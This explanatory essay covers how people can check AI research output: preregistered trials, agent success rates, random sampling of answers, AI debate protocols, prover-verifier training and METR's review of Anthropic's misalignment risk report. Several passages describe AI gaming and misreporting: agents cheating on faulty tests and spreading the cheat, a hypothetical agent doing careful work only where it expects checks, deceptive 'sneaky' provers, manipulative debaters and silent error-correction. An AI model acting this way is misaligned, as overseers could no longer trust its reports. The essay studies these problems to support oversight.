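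A well-designed test of a prediction made in advance can separate the effect of reminders from the effect of being organized. Before next month, the agent writes down its prediction that reminders will reduce missed appointments, what counts as missed, and how it will compare the groups. The hospital then sends reminders to patients chosen at random. Because chance decides who gets one, organized people should be about equally common in both groups. If the true rates of missed appointments are 12 percent without reminders and 8 percent with them, the hospital needs about 900 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

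Writing the prediction down also stops the agent from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. Suppose reminders do nothing, but the agent looks at 20 separate groups of patients, each with a 5 percent chance of showing a "significant" effect by accident. The chance that at least one group shows an effect is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 percent. An agent can run 20 analyses in a few minutes and report one of them. If it has to name the group beforehand, the chance of a false success falls to 5 percent.

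The hospital doesn't need all of these checks before it starts sending reminders. Reminders are cheap and easy to stop, so tracing and rerunning the analysis may be enough. But the hospital should wait for a randomized trial before accepting a claim that a lower dose of a drug works equally well, because a mistake could injure people.

### How often AI agents succeed at research tasks

Before checking a result, it helps to know how often similar ones are right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

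Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. An agent's good record on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

These figures can serve as starting odds if we assume that a completed task has a correct result and that every failure looks like a success until someone checks it. Suppose a check passes all correct results and one in ten incorrect ones. A result that passes is then about 97 percent likely to be correct if it comes from a kind of task with a 79 percent success rate, and about 77 percent likely if the success rate is 25 percent. In practice, many failures are obvious because the program crashes or the agent asks for help. The user can discard those immediately, so the remaining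 results start with better odds.

Epoch AI set a stricter standard by grading models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round in October, which tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff used the criteria they would apply to a human colleague. The two best models met 65 percent of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. Before the final scoring, Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that task.

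Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a second round from November with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and struggle to identify the key findings. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center.

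The two studies are compatible. OpenAI counted tasks that its agents finished without help, and many of those probably had a clear end point, such as a working program. Epoch's tasks required more judgment, and a single serious fault could make the work unacceptable. Reports can average 82 percent and still all be unusable without correction if each has one important mistake.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

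Success rates for a single agent can be misleading when many agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents solved programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade cheating to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

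Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid found that the increase came from telling the teams, in a single sentence, that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When he gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he left it out for teams with an empty record, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

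Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly, because a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record.

Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over the next three rounds. It reached only 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

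The results don't mean every team of agents will cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so it is unclear how often such cheating begins in ordinary research.

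People still have good reason to be careful with results from a team of agents. If the team accepted one bad shortcut early, many of its later results may contain the same fault, so agreement among the agents adds little confidence. A person who finds a cheat should remove it from the shared record instead of just labeling it rejected. They should also fix the faulty test and recheck the work of every agent that saw the cheat.

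### Accepting a tool because of its results

People can accept a tool without understanding how it works if they can measure what happens when others use it. Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the final results of such a test in *The Lancet*. About 106,000 women in Sweden took part in the randomized trial of AI in breast cancer screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest estimated risk.

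The radiologists with AI support found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent in the control group, without causing more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI support reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. The rest of the cancers, called interval cancers because doctors diagnose them between screenings, were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

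A higher detection rate can be misleading. Some small cancers would never have harmed the patient, and a system that found more of these would seem better without helping anyone. A drop in interval cancers would be stronger evidence that the system finds dangerous cancers earlier. The trial is good evidence that AI support finds more cancers with less work, but weaker evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

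The researchers tested the AI system without having to explain why it gave a particular mammogram a high score. They randomly assigned women to groups and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so the count did not rely on the software's judgment. This evidence applies to the system they tested, in a program where a radiologist still read every mammogram. A hospital that wanted to use the software alone would need another trial.

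### How many outputs to check

Few AI systems will get a trial of that size, and people often have too little time to check everything. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46 percent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. When an AI system does the same task many times, checking a random sample takes much less work than checking every result.

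Suppose an agent reads 10,000 medical papers and records how many patients each study had. The hospital picks 300 papers at random, compares the agent's numbers with the papers, and finds no mistakes. If the agent is wrong on a share p of the papers, the chance that one randomly chosen answer is correct is 1 − p. The chance that n of them are all correct is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−np</sup>

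If the fault rate is p, the chance that n random checks find no fault is about e<sup>−np</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So if n random checks find no fault, the fault rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For 300 clean checks, the bound is 1 percent, because a fault rate of 1 percent or higher would produce that result no more than about 5 percent of the time.

Under this bound, up to about 100 of the 10,000 answers could still be wrong. If the sample contains one mistake, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent. The calculation also assumes that the checkers notice every fault in the answers they examine. If they miss half the faults, they need 600 clean checks to support the same 1 percent bound.

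The sample also has to cover all the sources of error. Suppose 100 teams of agents each produce 50 answers, and a cheat has spread through five of the teams. If the hospital checks all the answers from six random teams, it checks 300 answers but has a 73 percent chance of missing all five bad teams. With the same effort, it could check three random answers from every team.

Random sampling protects poorly against rare but very harmful faults. If one answer in 10,000 contains a mistake that could kill a patient, 300 random checks have a 97 percent chance of missing every such mistake. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checks without finding one. Sorting the answers by how much harm a mistake could do is usually better. The hospital could check every recorded drug dose by hand and sample only the patient counts.

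The evidence also stops applying when the model changes. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, but an update that improves average performance can still make a model worse at a particular task. The hospital should record which version produced each answer and start a new sample after an update or a change in the inputs, for example from short modern papers to scanned ones from the 1960s.

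Sampling fails if the agent can tell which answers people will check. Suppose it knows that the hospital checks only papers published since 2020. It could do those carefully and guess the rest, and the hospital would find no mistakes however bad the other answers were. Training that rewards only the checked answers could produce this behavior even if the agent has no plan to deceive anyone. Vaid's experiments show how much a single sentence about acceptance can change what agents do. The hospital should therefore wait until all 10,000 answers are final before choosing the sample, and choose it with random numbers that the agent has never seen.

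## Accepting arguments that cannot be formalized

Random sampling is useful when an AI system answers the same kind of question thousands of times, but some decisions depend on one long argument. Suppose the hospital asks an AI system whether the law allows it to share patient records with a software company, and gets a 40-page memo arguing that it does.

A lawyer who knew Lean could enter the memo's premises as axioms and have Lean's kernel confirm that the conclusion follows. This would achieve little, because most of the doubt is about the premises. The kernel cannot determine whether the shared records are anonymous, or whether a court would consider the company's security "reasonable". The same problem arises in arguments for a new policy and in claims that an AI system is safe to release.

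### Why a convincing argument is weak evidence

People often find wrong arguments convincing, so reading the memo is an unreliable way to check it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Those who heard from a single AI advocate arguing for one answer were right 61.4 percent of the time beforehand and 60.0 percent afterwards. Among people who started with mainstream scientific views, accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 percent when the advocate disagreed with them. The advocates also tended to make people more confident whether or not their answers were right, so feeling sure after reading a one-sided memo is poor evidence that the memo is correct.

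Length makes this worse. Suppose the memo's conclusion depends on 20 steps, each 98 percent likely to be sound, and that errors in different steps are independent. The chance that all 20 are sound is

0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.67

A reader could find each of the memo's 20 steps nearly certain and still face a one-in-three chance that at least one is wrong. With 35 such steps, an error is more likely than not. To be 95 percent sure of all 20 steps, the reader would need to be about 99.7 percent sure of each.

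A failed step doesn't always make the conclusion false, as the Unbalanced Group Theorem showed. If the hospital has the right to share the records in half of the cases where the memo's argument fails, the conclusion is about 83 percent likely to be true. A second argument can also make the conclusion more likely. If two separate arguments share no premises and each has a 67 percent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is about 89 percent.

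The risk is also rarely spread evenly. Suppose 19 of the steps are 99.9 percent reliable and the other is only 70 percent reliable. The chance that all 20 are sound is about 69 percent, almost the same as before, but now the reader can raise it to about 98 percent by confirming the weak step. It is hard to know which step that is, especially if the writer has presented it with as much confidence as the rest.

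### How a debate narrows the question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI system to find a weak premise in an argument. Two systems argue for different answers in short, alternating statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each system benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

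In a version that narrows the dispute to one step, a debate about the patient records might go as follows:

1. One system argues that the hospital may share the records, and the other argues that it may not.
2. The first system lists its main reasons. One is that the records are anonymous.
3. The second system attacks this reason as the weakest, because the records include each patient's date of birth and postcode, which together could identify many people.
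4. The first system replies that the hospital's software removes both before sharing anything.
5. The judge opens one of the shared files and looks for a date of birth.

If the dates are there, the first system loses, even though the judge has checked only one fact and has not read the other 39 pages. If they aren't, the second system has wasted its challenge, and the judge has to trust that the second system would have challenged a weaker point if there had been one.

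The idea comes from the theory behind interactive proofs. In chess, a proof that White can force a win from some position has to cover every possible reply by Black, and the full list could be far too long to read. But if two perfect players play the game out, White wins exactly when the claim is true, and a judge only has to recognize checkmate. Similarly, Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with limited time could use a debate between perfect debaters to settle any question that an interactive proof can settle. A judge who hears only one side, and cannot question it, can settle only questions whose answers have short certificates that the judge can check.

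Real AI systems are not perfect debaters, and the original theory could require the honest side to do an impossible amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, later presented versions of debate for debaters with realistic computing power.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a program to recognize handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4 percent of the time. When two AI agents argued for different digits by taking turns revealing pixels, the program's accuracy rose to 88.9 percent.

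*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the mixed results of debates in words. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long passages. Debate did better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In a 2024 experiment of this kind by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people were right 88 percent of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. The debaters could quote the hidden text, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the judges got evidence as well as arguments. When judges and debaters had the same information, debate did not consistently produce better results than letting the judge answer directly.

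Two later studies asked judges for their answers before and after a debate:

| Judges and questions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, claims about COVID-19 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, little-known science and technology | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, same science questions | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same science questions | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The COVID-19 result comes from the experiment with the one-sided advocates. The other three come from Carro and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions on ten subjects. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

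The human judges in this study improved by about 16 points, while people who heard a single advocate did not improve (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after). However, each question had only two answers, so random guessing would have been right half the time. An accuracy of 57.6 percent is far too low for a hospital deciding whether it may legally share its records.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question helped people answer a related one. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be due to chance, but it isn't evidence that debate helps that model. Results for the AI judges ranged from clear gains to declines. This variation matters because a company that trains models with millions of debates would probably use AI judges for most of them.

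Using several judges helped when the judges were people. Group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when they voted and the researchers weighted the votes. No group method clearly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even with more of them. When AI panels that were not diverse discussed the question, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

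The comparison with a single advocate may also make debate look better than it is. Carro and colleagues had the advocate defend each of the two answers in separate runs, so it had to argue for the false answer in half of them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that a fairer comparison would let the advocate choose its side, as an AI system writing a memo usually does.

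Even when one debater is honest, a debate can end in the wrong verdict if style sways the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and choose the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or repeated emphasis on the first facts the reader had seen. On average, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

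Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict in the right direction, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. The study was also too small to show which technique was responsible. But training could strengthen the effect, because a system that wins by using jargon will learn to use more of it. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training with a weaker AI judge made models better at mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the judge. Another study that year found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than training on an AI model's ratings.

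### False arguments with no findable flaw

Debate relies on the honest side being able to point to the mistake in the other side's argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that in tests with people as both debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could build a long argument for a false answer without either side knowing where the flaw was. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

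For example, suppose that before anyone had factored RSA-896, a dishonest debater had claimed it was prime. The debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of RSA-896 into a million ranges and claims separately that each range contains no factor. The honest debater can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, so it knows that exactly one of the million claims is false but not which one. If the rules require it to choose one claim to attack, it has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing correctly. Questioning the dishonest debater won't help, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the factor is either.

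In this case the honest debater could show the judge the fast test, but legal and political arguments rarely have one. If the conclusion of a 500-step argument contradicts everything courts have done, an experienced lawyer may be convinced that the argument is wrong but be unable to say which step fails.

A judge who refused every argument this long would reject many true ones. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument can be short in a form that an AI system can judge but impossibly long when split into steps that a person can judge. Debate is attractive because the judge follows only one path through those steps, but splitting the argument also lets a dishonest debater hide a flaw among the steps.

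*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different roles for the two debaters. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low. They debate that smaller claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that the judge can settle.

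With RSA-896, the estimator no longer has to find the false claim. It can assign each of the million claims a one-in-a-million chance of being false, which is consistent with its estimate that exactly one of them is. To win, the prover has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If the prover has not located the factor, it can't do better than the estimator, and guessing gains it nothing on average. If it has, it can show that the estimator was too confident about that range, but only by revealing the factor, which disproves its own claim.

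This protocol works only if both sides have similar computing power and the judge is reliable on the small claims at the end. The experiment with detective stories gives some reason to doubt the judge's reliability. An honest prover also needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the estimated probabilities change slightly. A chain of 20 steps is not stable. If the estimator gives each step a 98 percent chance of holding instead of 99.9 percent, the chance that the whole chain holds falls from 98 to 67 percent, and the prover may not be able to show that any single estimate is wrong. An argument with several separate lines of evidence would be more stable.

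The stability assumption affects usefulness but not safety. Without it, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, but an honest prover may fail to get a true one accepted. The hospital would usually be better off rejecting a true argument than accepting a false one, since it could then ask a lawyer or keep the records to itself.

### Training models to write for a weaker checker

Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) tested this on grade-school math problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. Training ran for several rounds, so the verifier had to learn to catch increasingly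 subtle mistakes.

The verifier became harder to fool. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the same training can also produce a model that is good at deceiving people. A developer would have to be sure which role the finished model was playing.

Training a model to write checkable solutions also reduced its accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that the model trained this way solved 60 percent of the problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80 percent. People call this loss the "legibility tax".

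A model that solves 60 percent of problems can be a better choice than one that solves 80 percent if only the first model's solutions can be checked. Suppose a checker accepts all of the first model's correct solutions and catches 95 percent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 problems, the checker accepts 60 correct solutions and two wrong ones, so an accepted solution is about 97 percent likely to be right. A solution from the second model is only 80 percent likely to be right.

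The 2026 paper proposes avoiding the tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer, and the translator rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check. In the paper's experiments, this made solutions checkable without reducing accuracy. The translation must be faithful, so the translator must not silently correct the solver's mistakes. An AI system silently corrected a wrong factorization that Bastounis and his colleagues gave it to translate into Lean.

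These results are hard to extend to the hospital's memo because the verifier learned from math problems with known answers, and new legal questions don't have them. A company could train a verifier on old court cases, but it might then learn what a winning argument usually looks like, and imitating that look is easier than making a sound argument.

### METR's review of a safety argument

For now, people usually check an important argument by asking other experts to review it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long argument of this kind, divided into eight main claims. Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means that an AI model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

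Anthropic claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general is very unlikely to exist without the company knowing about it. It supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, details of how it trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. As a backup, it argues that even if a model does have such hidden misalignment, it thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

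Backups like this make an argument stronger than a simple chain of claims. If, for illustration, hidden misalignment had a 5 percent chance of existing and the safeguards had a 40 percent chance of failing against it, the combined risk would be 2 percent. But both claims rely on Anthropic having thought of the right dangers, which is a separate claim in the report. The report also includes among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken the evidence from testing.

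Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). They described their review as "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusions and whether Anthropic had overlooked a danger, but could not confirm that it described the company's monitoring or tests accurately. For a review a year earlier, METR had also interviewed key employees and received written answers and other internal documents, including a draft review by Anthropic's staff.

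The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could have followed every step correctly and still trusted the safeguards too much.

Anthropic could also veto the review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. That is reassuring about this review, but a veto still weakens the evidence from favorable reviews in general, because readers would never see any unfavorable ones the company blocked.

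Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These ties are a good reason to want a second reviewer who doesn't have them, but a weaker reason to dismiss what METR wrote, because much of it was critical of Anthropic.

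METR's best guess was that the risk was low. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk. It agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's argument also relied on its training and safeguards, which METR found much less convincing.

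This difference affects how long anyone can rely on the conclusion. If good training and strong safeguards had made the models safe, the same methods might also protect people from the next model. But if the models were safe because of what they couldn't do, each more capable model needs a new argument. In May, METR (2026) had likewise agreed with another of Anthropic's assessments, about AI that automates research, but found that the evidence in the company's report did not establish it.

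In November METR reviewed the August report's section on the same subject, this time with access to extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Under the new terms, Anthropic could still remove private information, but METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on that information. In a companion assessment, METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the company thought it could help other developers move faster. Outside readers therefore can't check whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusion.
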